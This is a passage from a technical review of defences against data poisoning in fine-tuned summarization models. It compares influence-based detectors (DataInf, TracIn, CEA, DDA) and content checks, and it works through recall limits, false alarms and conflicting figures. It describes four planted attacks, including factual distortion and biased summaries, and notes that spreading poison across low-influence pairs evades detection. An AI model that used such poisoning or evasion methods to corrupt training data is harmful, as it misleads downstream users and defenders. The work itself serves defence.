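The defender then computes the gradient of each pair's loss in the fine-tuned model. DataInf uses these gradients to estimate how much each pair affects the loss on each of 1,000 clean validation examples, and the defender averages the estimates to get one score per pair. The detector keeps only the 20% of pairs with the largest absolute scores as candidates. Scoring took about 14 minutes in the main set-up and about three hours for the larger language models.

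When the validation examples are clean, a poisoned pair should have a positive score, because extra weight on it raises the loss on honest summaries. Kwon and colleagues treated only large positive scores as suspicious when they used DataInf to find flipped labels. Ranking by absolute score also selects pairs with large negative scores, which help the model most, and these take places in the candidate set that poisoned pairs could have filled. Thota and Nilizadeh do not compare absolute and signed rankings, so it is unclear how many places the helpful pairs take.

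Length may also distort the ranking. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), a study that traces harmful answers back to training examples, notes that the size of a language model's gradient depends heavily on the length of the text. Thota and Nilizadeh's detector sums the loss over every word of the summary, so a long clean summary could outrank a short poisoned one on length alone. Scaling all gradients to the same size would remove this effect, but when Sindlinger and colleagues did so, very short texts ranked highest instead.

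### The four content checks

Each check corresponds to one of the four attacks that the researchers planted.

| Check | How it works | A pair fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | A RoBERTa classifier labels the document and the summary as negative, neutral or positive | One is positive and the other is negative |
| Toxicity | Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier with 12 billion parameters, reads the summary | The summary falls into any harmful category, such as hate or threats |
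| Factual consistency | AlignScore, a language-model-based metric, rates from 0 to 1 how well the document supports the summary | The score is below a threshold set on clean data |
| Group bias | A program counts negative descriptions of each demographic group in the summary | The gap between the highest and lowest counts is above a threshold set on clean data |

The sentiment check flags a summary only if the classifier labels the document positive and the summary negative, or the reverse. This avoids false alarms when an unpoisoned summary is more neutral in tone than its source. However, the check can't flag any summary of a document labeled neutral. The classifier was trained on tweets and would probably label much scientific writing neutral, and three of the six datasets in the experiments consist of scientific writing. The high average recall for sentiment inversion is therefore surprising.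 Separate results for the scientific datasets would help to explain it, but the paper reports only averages.

For toxicity, Thota and Nilizadeh describe the target as an unsafe summary of a neutral document, but their formula uses only the summary. An accurate summary of a violent crime might therefore fail the check.

Planted factual errors are harder to detect because they are so small. Changing "March" to "May" in the hospital example from earlier leaves every other statement correct, so AlignScore may drop only slightly. A threshold strict enough to catch that drop may also flag unpoisoned summaries that contain a detail missing from the document. Thota and Nilizadeh do not report the threshold or how they derived it from the clean data.

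The bias check uses this score for a summary $s$:

$$\text{BiasScore}(s) = \max_{g \in G} f(g, s) - \min_{g \in G} f(g, s).$$

Here $G$ is the set of demographic groups that a program finds in the summary, and $f(g, s)$ is the number of negative or harmful descriptors near mentions of group $g$. Suppose a summary mentions "the emotional chief executive, Maria Ortega, and her deputy, Paul Reed", and the program counts "emotional" as negative. The count is 1 for women and 0 for men, so the score is 1. If the summary leaves out the deputy, women are the only group in $G$, so the highest and lowest counts are the same and the score is 0, however insulting the description is. The check could avoid this by including groups that the summary does not mention, but the paper does not specify that it does.

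The bias check also misses some of the attack's edits. Swapping a pronoun or giving a woman's job to a man adds no negative descriptor, so the score does not change. Yet the reported recall for bias poison is 84% to 88%. The factual check may catch many of these pairs, since a summary with "he" where the document has "she" contradicts its source. The paper does not break the flags down by check, so the bias check's own contribution is unknown.

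### Detection rates

Thota and Nilizadeh tested nine models. BART-Large, T5-Small, Flan-T5-Large and Pegasus-Large are encoder-decoder models, which have separate parts for reading the document and writing the summary. The other five, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Vicuna 13B and two versions of Qwen, are general language models. The training pairs came from two news datasets, three scientific ones and WikiSum, which the paper classes as encyclopedic.

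The experiments used 2,000 to 30,000 training pairs. The detailed detection results cover only a 10% poison share and are averages over the six datasets and over training sets of 5,000 to 30,000 pairs. The table below averages those results over the nine models, with the range across models in brackets. All entries are percentages.

| Objective | Poison in top 10% of ranking | Poison in top 20% | Poison in top 50% | Precision after checks | Reported recall |
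|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment inversion | 65 | 83 (80–86) | 94 | 93 (90–95) | 90 (88–93) |
| Toxic injection | 61 | 79 (76–83) | 92 | 94 (91–96) | 91 (89–94) |
| Factual distortion | 59 | 77 (74–81) | 91 | 90 (88–92) | 88 (86–90) |
| Representational bias | 56 | 74 (71–78) | 89 | 88 (86–90) | 86 (84–88) |

A random ranking would put 20% of the poison in the top 20%, so the influence ranking does about four times as well as chance. Sentiment inversion is the easiest objective to find by influence. Toxic summaries rank slightly lower, but the content checks make up for this, probably because a safety classifier easily recognizes open insults. Representational bias is the hardest to find at both stages, followed by factual distortion.

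The top 20% of the influence ranking contains 77% of the factual poison, only about six points less than for sentiment inversion. In theory, the gap should be larger, because a fully inverted summary conflicts with its document in many places, while a factual distortion may change one word in a hundred. The gradient for the distorted summary is a sum over all its words, and nearly all of them are still correct.

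The attacker's choice of pairs may explain this. Thota and Nilizadeh altered high-influence pairs in 2024. The standard attack in 2026 seems to do the same, since one of the attacks designed to evade the detector differs from it by spreading the poison across pairs of high, medium and low influence. Many high-influence pairs would probably stay near the top of the ranking after a one-word edit.

When GPT-5-mini wrote the factual and bias poison, it may have introduced small changes in style that increased the gradients. To test this, researchers could ask GPT-5-mini to reword some clean summaries without changing their meaning, then check whether those pairs also rise in the ranking. The paper does not include this control.

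The choice of model made little difference. BART-Large had the best results and Vicuna 13B the worst, but their shares of poison in the top 20% differed by only six or seven percentage points. T5-Small and Llama 3 8B had identical figures for three of the four objectives, although Llama is more than 100 times as large.

It also made little difference whether DataInf's error bound was tight. The larger models used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the frozen parameters in compressed form, while the encoder-decoder models seem to have trained all their parameters. Kwon and colleagues' bound on DataInf's error is much looser when all parameters are trained. But the top 20% contained an average of 80% of the poison for the encoder-decoder models and 78% for the larger models.

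Other researchers have had less success with influence rankings on language models. *f-INE* (2025) introduces a way to estimate influence that allows for random differences between training runs, and tests it on a chatbot that poisoned instructions had made more negative about a chosen topic. When the topic was Joe Biden, the top 20% of the ranking contained just over 60% of the poisoned instructions, compared with 44% for another method, LESS. The queries came from a test set about Biden and so matched the attack, which should have made the task easier than ranking against general clean summaries.

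The contrast with Li, Zhao and colleagues is greater. When 8% of their training examples were harmful, DataInf's top 20 contained only 10% to 14% of the 20 harmful examples. The closest figure in the summarizer experiments, the share of poison in the top 10%, is 53% to 69%. The studies differ in two ways. Li, Zhao and colleagues ranked the examples separately for each harmful answer, while Thota and Nilizadeh averaged influence over 1,000 summaries, which should cancel out some of the noise. Li, Zhao and colleagues also did not choose their harmful examples for high influence.

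### The limit on recall

The paper reports a recall of 93% for BART with sentiment inversion, but the detector's design allows at most 86%. The top 20% of the ranking contains 86% of the poisoned pairs, and the content checks can remove pairs from this set but cannot add any. If 1,000 pairs in a training set of 10,000 were poisoned, 860 of them would be in the top 20%. Even if all 860 failed a check, the detector would miss the other 140.

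The same problem appears in all 36 combinations of model and objective. Averaging over datasets and training sizes cannot explain it, because if recall is at most the share of poison in the candidate set in every run, then average recall is at most the average share.

The most likely explanation is that Thota and Nilizadeh calculated recall as a fraction of the poisoned pairs in the candidate set, not of all poisoned pairs. This fits the caption of their results table, which describes precision and recall "after filtering on Top-20% candidates", but conflicts with their definition of recall, which refers to all poisoned samples and to the two stages together.

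If this reading is correct, the checks for BART flagged 800 of the 860 poisoned candidate pairs (93%), and the whole detector had a recall of 80%. This is the best of the 36 results, and the worst is about 60%, for Vicuna with representational bias.

| Objective | Poison in top 20% | Recall as reported | Recall of the whole detector, if the reported figure covers candidates only |
|---|---|---|---|
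| Sentiment inversion | 83% | 90% | 75% |
| Toxic injection | 79% | 91% | 72% |
| Factual distortion | 77% | 88% | 68% |
| Representational bias | 74% | 86% | 64% |

The average over all four objectives is about 70%, so a defender who deleted the flagged pairs would leave roughly 300 of the 1,000 poisoned pairs, or about 3% of the remaining data. This may be tolerable for some attacks. In the 2024 experiments, Thota and Nilizadeh found that inverted summaries caused only slight changes at a poison share of 5%. But they have not published a similar curve for factual distortion or representational bias, where a few wrong dates or slurs could do harm without visibly shifting the averages.

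### Why the cut is at 20%

Thota and Nilizadeh run the content checks on the top 20% of the influence ranking, as a compromise between missing poison and flagging clean pairs by mistake. They report that keeping only the top 10% reduces recall to between 71% and 73%, and that keeping the top 50% triples the number of false positives.

Their results can be used to estimate the effect of other cuts. The checks flagged an average of 89% of the poisoned candidates across all models and objectives. The reported precision implies that the checks also flagged about 5.8% of the clean candidates. The table applies these two rates to 10,000 pairs, 1,000 of them poisoned, on the assumption that the checks work equally well throughout the ranking.

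| Pairs that go to the checks | Poisoned | Clean | Estimated precision | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 606 | 394 | 96% | 54% |
| Top 20% | 784 | 1,216 | 91% | 70% |
| Top 50% | 912 | 4,088 | 77% | 81% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 9,000 | 63% | 89% |

Going from 20% to 50% puts 3.4 times as many clean pairs through the checks, which is close to the tripling of false positives in the paper. It would also catch about 110 more poisoned pairs and raise about 165 more false alarms. A defender who has time to read the flagged pairs might prefer 50%, while one who plans to delete them unread has more reason to stay at 20%.

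The best cut also depends on how much poison there is, which the defender does not know. Thota and Nilizadeh describe their defence as covering poison shares from 2.5% to 50%, but if half the pairs were poisoned, a fixed cut at the top 20% could catch at most 40% of the poison, even with a perfect ranking. Rare poison lowers precision. If only 1% of the pairs were poisoned and all the other rates stayed the same, the detector would flag about 70 poisoned pairs and 110 clean ones, for a precision of 39%.

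### How much the ranking contributes

The content checks appear to contribute at least as much as the influence ranking to isolating poisoned pairs, although Thota and Nilizadeh describe influence as the primary signal and the checks as secondary filters. The ranking raises the proportion of poisoned pairs from 10% in the full dataset to 39% in the candidate set, and the checks then raise it to 91%.

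An ablation, which removes one part of a system to measure its contribution, would have tested this directly. The obvious one would skip the influence ranking and run the four checks on every training pair. In the estimate above, this raises recall from 70% to 89% but lowers precision from 91% to 63%. The actual results could be better or worse. If unusual but honest summaries tend both to have high influence and to fail the checks, the clean pairs outside the candidate set would cause fewer false alarms than estimated, and the ranking would contribute less. If low-influence poison is subtler, the checks would miss more of it and recall would rise less.

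The paper has no ablation of this kind and no comparison with a simpler ranking, such as one by each pair's own loss. Thota and Nilizadeh planned to compare the precision and recall of DataInf with those of TracIn, but they report only how well the model recovered after the repair step with each method. So their results do not show whether DataInf detects poison better than TracIn, or whether influence is worth computing when the content checks need little enough compute to run on every pair.

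Thota and Nilizadeh also designed the checks for the attacks they planted, an advantage a real defender would lack. An overlong summary, as in the "Briefly" attack, could pass all four checks even if its pair ranked at the top. Thota and Nilizadeh acknowledge that new attacks may require new checks.

It is unclear whether the researchers ran all four checks in every experiment. The method section describes flagging a pair if it fails any of them. If all four ran each time, the number of clean pairs that fail should depend little on which attack was planted, since the clean pairs come from the same datasets. But BART's precision implies that 2.8% of clean candidates failed in the toxicity experiments, 3.7% in the sentiment experiments, 5.3% in those on factual distortion and 6.3% in those on bias.

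This variation could arise partly because each attack changes the model and therefore the ranking. It could also arise if each experiment used only the check that matched its attack. A real defender does not know the attacker's objective and would have to run all four checks. If no clean candidate failed more than one check, about 18% of BART's clean candidates would be flagged, and its precision for sentiment inversion would fall from 95% to about 80%.

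### Other conflicting figures

The paper gives different figures for the share of poison in the top 20%. The method section gives 87% to 89%, but the highest figure in the results table is 86%. For sentiment and toxicity, the discussion of the results gives 80% to 88%, while the table gives 76% to 86%. For factual distortion and bias, the discussion gives 75% to 83%, while the table gives 71% to 81%. The discussion covers poisoning rates from 5% to 20% and the table only 10%, which may account for some of the difference.

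The reported precision also varies between passages. It is 85% to 92% in the abstract, 92.6% in the summary of the detection results, and 89.2% in a baseline figure from the tests against attackers who know the detector. The 36 entries in the main table average 90.9%. The table's average for sentiment inversion alone is 92.6%, so the figure presented for the whole detector may describe only that objective. Thota and Nilizadeh write that precision exceeds 88% and recall exceeds 86% for every objective, but on representational bias four of the nine models are below both figures and three others only match them.

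The results are also unusually regular, with precision exactly two percentage points higher than the reported recall in 34 of the 36 combinations. Precision, unlike recall, depends on how many clean pairs fail the checks, so there is no obvious reason for the gap to stay the same across such different models and attacks. The table lacks error bars and separate results by dataset or training size, which might clarify this.

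These conflicts don't rule out the main finding that influence ranking followed by content checks can find most of the planted poison with few false alarms, but the exact percentages need independent confirmation. No revised or peer-reviewed version of the paper seems to have appeared by October 2026, and no other group seems to have published a replication. Anyone attempting one would have to guess some settings, because the paper omits the two calibrated thresholds and the amount of damping in DataInf. The appendix it cites for the derivation of DataInf contains only examples of altered documents and summaries.

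## Planted factual errors in summarizers: tracing back from bad summaries

*Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models* (Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto, 2022) describes a method, CEA, for tracing a few known wrong summaries back to the training pairs that taught the model the error. Unlike Thota and Nilizadeh's detector, CEA needs examples of the harm it is looking for. It was meant for careless data rather than attacks, but Ladhak and colleagues tested it by swapping names in reference summaries, which is close to factual distortion. CEA ranked the altered pairs almost perfectly, while TracIn, which adds up gradient products over checkpoints, did poorly. Those results come from one small model, and CEA's reported results were much weaker in a 2024 test on larger models.

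### Comparing a bad summary with its correction

The defender collects a few bad summaries and corrects each with the smallest possible edit. If the model wrote "China won the toss" about an England cricket match, the correction is "England won the toss". The defender then makes two copies of the model. One takes a few gradient steps towards the corrected summaries, ending at parameters $\theta_{\text{fix}}$, and the other takes the same number towards the bad ones, ending at $\theta_{\text{bad}}$. The score of a training pair $z$ is the difference in its loss:

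$$C(z) = \ell(z, \theta_{\text{fix}}) - \ell(z, \theta_{\text{bad}}).$$

A pair scores high if it fits the error better than the correction. Suppose each copy takes a single small step of size $\eta$ from the original parameters $\theta$. Then, with $q_{\text{bad}}$ for a bad summary and $q_{\text{fix}}$ for its correction,

$$C(z) \approx \eta\,\nabla \ell(z, \theta) \cdot \big(\nabla \ell(q_{\text{bad}}, \theta) - \nabla \ell(q_{\text{fix}}, \theta)\big).$$

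This score is TracIn's gradient product for the bad summary minus the same product for the corrected one. A summary's gradient is a sum over its words, and the two versions share nearly all of them. Words before the swapped name contribute equally to both gradients, so they cancel exactly. Later words nearly cancel, which leaves mostly the contribution of the name itself.

In an invented example, each gradient has two parts. The first reflects the topic, cricket, and the second reflects the choice of name, with $+1$ for "China" and $-1$ for "England". The bad cricket summary has the gradient $(3, 1)$, and its correction has $(3, -1)$.

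| Training pair | Gradient | Product with bad summary | Product with correction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cricket report that never mentions England | (3, 0) | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Altered football report, "China" | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Clean football report, "England" | (0, −1) | −1 | 1 | −2 |

Ranking by plain influence puts the harmless cricket report first because it shares a topic with the query, while ranking by the difference in influence puts the altered pair first. Δ-Influence later applied a similar idea to images by changing the label of a misclassified image.

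Computing $C(z)$ takes a few gradient steps for each kind of error and two loss calculations for each training pair. Unlike TracIn and DataInf, it doesn't require the defender to compute or store a gradient for every pair.

Scores for single pairs are still noisy, so Ladhak and colleagues add a step they call distillation. They label the 500 highest-scoring pairs as errors and the 500 lowest-scoring pairs as good, then train Electra, a small pre-trained language model, to distinguish them. They use the trained classifier to score the whole dataset. In the invented example, the lowest-scoring pairs are clean reports about England, so the classifier would be trained on altered and unaltered versions of much the same kind of pair. It effectively learns a content check from the ranking, whereas Thota and Nilizadeh chose their checks by hand.

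Groups of 500 suit a dataset with hundreds of thousands of pairs. In a fine-tuning set of 2,000 pairs with 100 poisoned, at least 400 of the 500 supposed errors would be clean. A defender with a small dataset would need smaller groups, and the paper does not test how well the classifier learns from them.

### The planted test

Ladhak and colleagues used XSum, a dataset of about 204,000 BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries. They chose four pairs of place names, such as England and China. Wherever the first name appeared in both an article and its summary, they replaced it in the summary with the second name, with a probability of one half. They fine-tuned BART-base, a smaller version of BART, on the altered data for ten epochs (passes through the data). For each swap, they picked five generated summaries that repeated the error and corrected them by restoring the original name.

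They compared CEA with TracIn and with BM25, a keyword search that gives more weight to rare words. The table shows auPR as a percentage.

| Swap | Altered pairs | Poison share | CEA | BM25 | TracIn | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England to China | 2,383 | 1.17% | 94.14 | 31.65 | 5.70 | 1.15 |
| Wales to Scotland | 1,881 | 0.92% | 90.32 | 7.70 | 2.66 | 0.92 |
| Australia to France | 722 | 0.35% | 91.73 | 9.60 | 2.44 | 0.39 |
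| London to Belfast | 1,234 | 0.60% | 96.40 | 2.70 | 2.05 | 0.60 |
| Mean | | | 93.15 | 12.91 | 3.21 | 0.77 |

BARTScore, a method based on the model's internal representations, averaged 3.91. Keyword search with BM25 beat both BARTScore and TracIn on average, but its success depended on the names. "China" rarely appears beside English football clubs, so searching for that combination leads to altered pairs. "Scotland" and "Belfast" are less useful search terms because they appear in many unaltered BBC summaries.

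TracIn's ranking was better than its auPR suggests. Ladhak and colleagues also report auROC, the chance that a randomly chosen altered pair ranks above a randomly chosen clean one. It is 50% for a random ranking and does not depend on the poison share. TracIn's auROC was between 69% and 75%, while CEA's was between 98% and nearly 100%. But most of the swaps had more than 99 clean pairs for every altered one, so a ranking as good as TracIn's still places many clean pairs above the typical altered pair.

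To see which part of CEA does the work, the researchers removed parts of it in the London-Belfast test.

| Version | auPR (%) |
|---|---|
| Full CEA | 96.40 |
| Without the classifier | 86.47 |
| Without the contrast | 17.72 |
| TracIn | 2.05 |
| TracIn with the contrast and the classifier | 86.83 |

The contrast matters most. The discussion of the results suggests that the version without it also lacks the classifier, but this is unclear. If it does, the contrast alone adds about 69 points, and taking real gradient steps instead of multiplying gradients adds about 16. TracIn also improves greatly with the contrast and the classifier, so gradient products contain the necessary information once the defender has something to subtract.

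London-Belfast was also CEA's best case, and it understates how much the classifier helps. On the Wales-Scotland swap, the score was about 69 without the classifier and 90 with it. Using ten bad summaries instead of five raised the score without the classifier to 72, and using more than ten did not help.

The method is not very sensitive to its settings. Taking 20 gradient steps instead of three lowered the London-Belfast score without the classifier from 86 to 84. The choice of checkpoint had a larger effect. Ladhak and colleagues took their gradient steps from an early checkpoint, which scored 86 on the England-China swap without the classifier, while the final checkpoint scored 77. A defender who kept only the finished summarizer should expect a score closer to 77.

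The researchers list eleven checkpoints, numbered from 0 to 10, for a run of ten epochs. If checkpoint 0 is the model before fine-tuning, it scored 82 without having seen any altered pairs. CEA's score would then mostly measure whether a pair contains the same kind of error as the bad summaries, and less whether it caused them. This may be enough to find altered pairs, but it weakens the claim that the method traces causes.

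### Repeating the test on larger models

In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024) planted the same four swaps in XSum and fine-tuned three chat models. Each model had about 7 billion parameters, roughly 50 times as many as BART-base. They compared CEA with their own method, Debias and Denoise Attribution (DDA). The table gives each study's auROC range in percentages.

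| Method | BART-base, 2022 | Three 7B models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| CEA | 98–100 | 57–72 |
| BM25 | 76–88 | 69–78 |
| TracIn (rescaled version in 2024) | 69–75 | 52–61 |
| DDA | not tested | 82–94 |

CEA fell from nearly perfect to worse than keyword search, and its average dropped by about 35 points. Part of the drop must come from differences in the test, because the average for BM25, which does not use the model, still fell by about seven points.

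A change in the contrast could explain much of the rest. Ladhak and colleagues subtract the corrected version of the same summary, so the shared words cancel. Wu and colleagues describe a set of 50 test summaries with the error and a set of 50 without it. If the two sets summarize different documents, subtracting one from the other leaves most of the topic differences in place. Wu and colleagues also do not say whether they ran CEA's classifier. Their results therefore show that some form of CEA can fail on larger models, but they may not be a fair test of the original method.

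DDA keeps a contrast between summaries with and without the error and adds two corrections. It subtracts the influence score that each pair has in the base model, before fine-tuning, and it averages the scores over the checkpoints:

$$\text{score}(z, q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_{\theta_i}(z, q) - I_{\theta_0}(z, q).$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the base model, $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$ are the checkpoints and $I$ is a plain gradient product. Two cricket reports already resemble each other in the base model, so the subtraction removes some of the similarity that doesn't come from fine-tuning. On the England-China swap with Llama 2, DDA had an auROC of 93%. This fell to 68% without the base-model correction and to 85% without the averaging.

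In one case, Llama 2 summarized a cricket series between England and Sri Lanka as one between China and Sri Lanka. DDA traced this summary to training pairs that called the footballer John Terry a former China captain and the cricketer Stuart Broad a China pace bowler. The paper's abstract gives an average auROC of 91.64%, but this is for Llama 2 only, and the average over all three models is 89.6%.

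Between 63% and 71% of the 500 pairs that DDA ranked highest had the right kind of error. Wu and colleagues call this measure recall, though their formula is for precision. A defender who deleted all 500 pairs would also lose 144 to 187 that didn't have that kind of error.

### Why influence failed in one experiment and worked in the other

TracIn ranked altered pairs poorly in 2022, but in 2026 DataInf placed 77% of the examples with planted factual errors in the top fifth of its ranking. The two experiments differ in almost every way that could affect the results.

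| | Name swaps, 2022 | Factual distortion, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Poison share | 0.35% to 1.17% for each swap | 10% |
| Planted error | One swap repeated hundreds of times | A different fact in each pair |
| Choice of pairs | Random half of those with the name | Apparently pairs with high influence |
| Query set | Five bad summaries | 1,000 clean summaries |
| Plain influence method | TracIn | DataInf |
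| Content checks | None | Four |
| Reported measure | auPR of the whole ranking | Precision and recall after the checks |

Much of the contrast comes from the poison share and how each study reports its results. In the 2026 study, the top 10% of the influence ranking contained 59% of the factual poison, and 59% of the pairs in that top 10% were poisoned. Suppose the same ranking method were applied to 10,000 pairs with a poison share of 0.76%, the average in the 2022 test. The same cutoff would select about 45 poisoned pairs and 450 clean ones, a precision of 9%.

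DataInf still ranked the factual distortions better than TracIn ranked the name swaps. DataInf's figures for the top 10%, 20%, 50% and 70% imply an auROC of about 87%, compared with an average of 72% for TracIn. The poison share cannot directly explain this gap, because auROC does not depend on that share.

The poison share may have an indirect effect through the query set. In the mean-fitting example, a clean query has a gradient of $-2p$ at a poison share of $p$, which is $-0.2$ at 10% poison but only $-0.015$ at 0.76%. Averaging 1,000 queries reduces random variation to about 3% of its size for a single query. If single gradients varied by about 1 in the same units, the remaining noise of 0.03 would be a sixth of the signal at 10% poison and twice the signal at 0.76%. In a model with many parameters, this noise would raise the scores of clean pairs that happen to share irrelevant features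 with the validation summaries.

In the same example, the gradient of a bad summary is $2(1-p)$, which stays close to 2 when poison is rare, so it does not have this weakness. But it also reflects the topic and wording of one document, and five queries are too few to average these out. Bad summaries therefore seem better suited to rare poison, provided the defender can cancel the effect of the topic, and clean queries to common poison.

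Experiments on chat models partly support this account. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* planted a small set of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then used the models' harmful answers as queries. DataInf, the method that worked in 2026, had an auPR of only 0.02 to 0.14. The paper's own method, which compares internal activations and how they would have to change to start the answer, scored at least 0.997 on the same data. The harmful answers therefore held enough information to find the planted examples, but DataInf did not extract it.

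Related work also suggests that standard influence functions respond to form more than meaning. *Concept Influence* (2026) adds features with a recognizable meaning to the influence calculation and finds training examples closer in meaning to the unwanted behaviour. Standard influence functions gave high scores to examples with relevant syntax, but removing small sets of examples they identified still reduced the behaviour.

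The choice of altered pairs probably matters too. Ladhak and colleagues changed "England" in a random half of the eligible summaries, so the poison share among those pairs was 50%. In the mean-fitting example, clean and poisoned examples have equal absolute influence at that share. When a model cannot predict which name to write, the altered summaries pull it one way and the clean ones pull it equally hard the other way. Ranking by absolute influence, as Thota and Nilizadeh do, would tend to place both groups near the top, while CEA separates them because it uses the sign of the influence.

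The 2026 attack appears to have focused on high-influence pairs, which probably also helped DataInf. When Thota and Nilizadeh spread the poison across pairs of high, medium and low influence, their detector's recall fell.

The content checks, which raised the proportion of poisoned pairs from 39% to 90% for factual distortion, explain most of the difference between the headline figures. CEA had no comparable check in the planted test, although looking for names that appear in the summary but not in the article should catch many of the swaps. Simple methods can also perform well in other settings. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that trace outputs to training data, found that classifiers that don't use influence sometimes matched or outperformed methods that do. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) studied models that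 become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on narrow bad advice, and found that both influence scores and a harmfulness score that needs no access to the model identified the examples that mattered.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A researcher could start from the XSum swaps and change one condition at a time, measuring auROC and auPR before any content check:

- Replace the five bad summaries with 1,000 clean ones, first with TracIn and then with DataInf.
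- Raise the poison share to 10% by keeping all 2,383 England-China pairs and reducing the rest of the dataset to about 21,400 clean pairs.
- Alter the eligible pairs with the highest influence instead of a random half.
- Change a different fact in each pair instead of repeating one swap.

TracIn had an auROC of 73% on the original England-China test. If clean queries alone raised this to nearly 87%, the query set would explain most of the gap. If the auROC rose only when the attacker chose influential pairs, the 2026 results would depend on a choice that a careful attacker could avoid. Running CEA under the same conditions would show whether its advantage holds at 10% poison and whether it can find errors that do not repeat.

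Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The closest evidence on the influence method itself comes from Thota and Nilizadeh, who compared DataInf and TracIn after the repair step, at a poison share of 10%. The model stopped showing the planted behaviour in 85% of cases with DataInf and 68% with TracIn.

### What the defender has to know first

Before CEA can be used, someone has to notice the bad behaviour and write the corrections. This was easy in the planted test because the researchers knew which names they had swapped and could search the output for them. A real defender has to spot an incorrect summary through ordinary reading, then find a few more with the same error.

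CEA needs several similar errors, which limits the attacks it can find. In the XSum test, each search covered one swap that hundreds of training pairs shared. In the 2026 factual attack, one pair may have a false date and another a false company name. Correcting "May" to "March" in a generated summary points towards pairs that made the same substitution, and there may be only one or none. Jiao and colleagues raise a related concern that tests of factual tracing tend to reward methods that simply match words, and they paraphrased part of their data to reduce that overlap. The XSum test has no such safeguard, since every altered pair for a given swap contains the same inserted name.

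Nobody seems to have tested CEA on summarizers poisoned to produce toxic, inverted or biased summaries, and it may work better or worse on these than on factual errors. For a toxic summary, the correction could delete only the insult, so the contrast would isolate it. Correcting an inverted summary means changing nearly every statement, which leaves fewer shared words to cancel. Representational bias is harder still, because a reader who sees one "emotional chief executive" has little reason to report it.

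Ladhak and colleagues acknowledge that a model can also make errors by learning misleading patterns from clean data, and that removing the pairs CEA selects may not help in such cases. The classifier would still learn to recognize the 500 top-ranked pairs, even if none of them were bad. On real newspaper data, where many reference summaries contain invented names, removing the selected pairs and retraining did reduce the error.

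## Ordinary errors in clean data and the cost of removing the wrong examples

A fine-tuning set that no attacker has touched still contains document-summary pairs that a detector can mistake for poison. In XSum, the dataset behind the name-swap tests, most reference summaries include something their articles do not support. In a New York Times dataset, about 18% of the training summaries name a person the article never mentions. Removing such pairs can improve a summarizer even if no one planted them, but removing useful pairs can make it worse. When a pair is wrongly flagged, gradient-ascent unlearning, the repair step in Thota and Nilizadeh's defence, can damage the summarizer more than retraining without that pair.

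### Honest summaries that go beyond their sources

The reference summaries in XSum are introductions that BBC journalists wrote for their own articles. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), three trained annotators compared 500 of these summaries with their articles. All three marked at least one word as unsupported in 76.9% of the summaries. 73.1% of the summaries added information that the article lacks (extrinsic content), 7.4% misrepresented information in the article (intrinsic content), and a few did both.

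Most of these additions are probably true. For example, one summary dates a London mayoral election to 2016, although its article doesn't give the year. Even an intrinsic error can be harmless, as when a journalist writes "President Obama" in summarizing an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them. Maynez and colleagues assumed the journalists' summaries were factual and did not check them against outside sources, so their study does not show how many are false.

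XSum is probably an extreme case, because its summaries come from the opening lines of the articles, which often contain details that the rest of the text does not repeat. Thota and Nilizadeh did not use XSum, and their six datasets may contain less unsupported content.

Maynez and colleagues also tried a classifier that predicts whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It labelled 20% of the journalists' summaries as contradictions, but the annotators found misrepresentations in only 7.4%, so by their standard most of those labels were wrong. The classifier was trained on pairs of single sentences, which prepared it poorly for whole articles, and newer metrics such as AlignScore may do better. But a check that flags 20% of clean pairs would raise 380 false alarms in a set of 2,000 pairs with 100 poisoned. Even if it caught all the poisoned pairs, nearly four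 out of five flags would be wrong.

### Bylines and restaurant descriptions

Ladhak and colleagues looked for invented names in the New York Times data. They used spaCy, a text-processing program, to find the names of people in each summary, and marked the pair if every word of at least one name was missing from the article. This rule removed about 23,000 training pairs. A BART-Large model they fine-tuned on all the data wrote unsupported names in 18.05% of its summaries, almost the same rate as in its training data.

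Many of the names that appear in training summaries but not in the source text are real. One summary reads "Joanne Starkey reviews Villa Doria restaurant in Bellmore, Long Island", and Starkey is presumably the critic, though the review's text doesn't name her. After thousands of such pairs, a model learns to start summaries of reviews with a critic's name, even when it can only guess which critic. The model named Ben Brantley for a review that the reference summary credits to Peter Marks. It learned to make false statements from a legitimate convention, as it would from a factual distortion attack.

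The E2E dataset, which pairs structured facts about restaurants with written descriptions, has a similar problem. Ladhak and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 40% of it contains semantic noise. Models trained on it leave out facts or add new ones, for instance by placing a riverside coffee shop in the city centre. The researchers used handwritten correction rules to decide which pairs were faulty. A random ranking had an auPR of 50.5% against those rules, so the rules must apply to about half of the training pairs. The paper does not explain why this is higher than the 40% estimate.

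### What a consistency check can show about intent

A factual-consistency check can give the same low score whether the mismatch comes from a critic's byline, a journalist's background knowledge, a careless mistake or a planted date. A low score may be a good reason to read the pair, but it doesn't show who caused the mismatch or why.

A planted factual error, such as changing "March" to "May", contradicts the article, while most unsupported content in XSum's honest summaries only adds to it. A perfect check that flagged contradictions and ignored additions would therefore leave more than 90% of those honest summaries unflagged. An automatic check can fall far short of this, as the classifier's 20% shows, and an attacker could evade even a perfect check by adding a false detail about something the article does not cover.

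Repetition is a better clue to tampering, but the New York Times bylines also repeat across many pairs. Stronger evidence usually comes from outside the text, such as a pair's source and the date it entered the dataset. If an attacker has released an altered copy of a public dataset such as MultiNews, comparing it with the original would reveal every changed summary without any influence scores.

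### How false alarms add up

Thota and Nilizadeh's detector flags a candidate if it fails any one of four content checks. Suppose that each of $k$ checks wrongly flags a fraction $p$ of clean pairs, and that the checks make their mistakes independently. A clean pair passes all of them with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the combined false positive rate is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

| False positive rate of each check | Two checks | Four checks | Eight checks |
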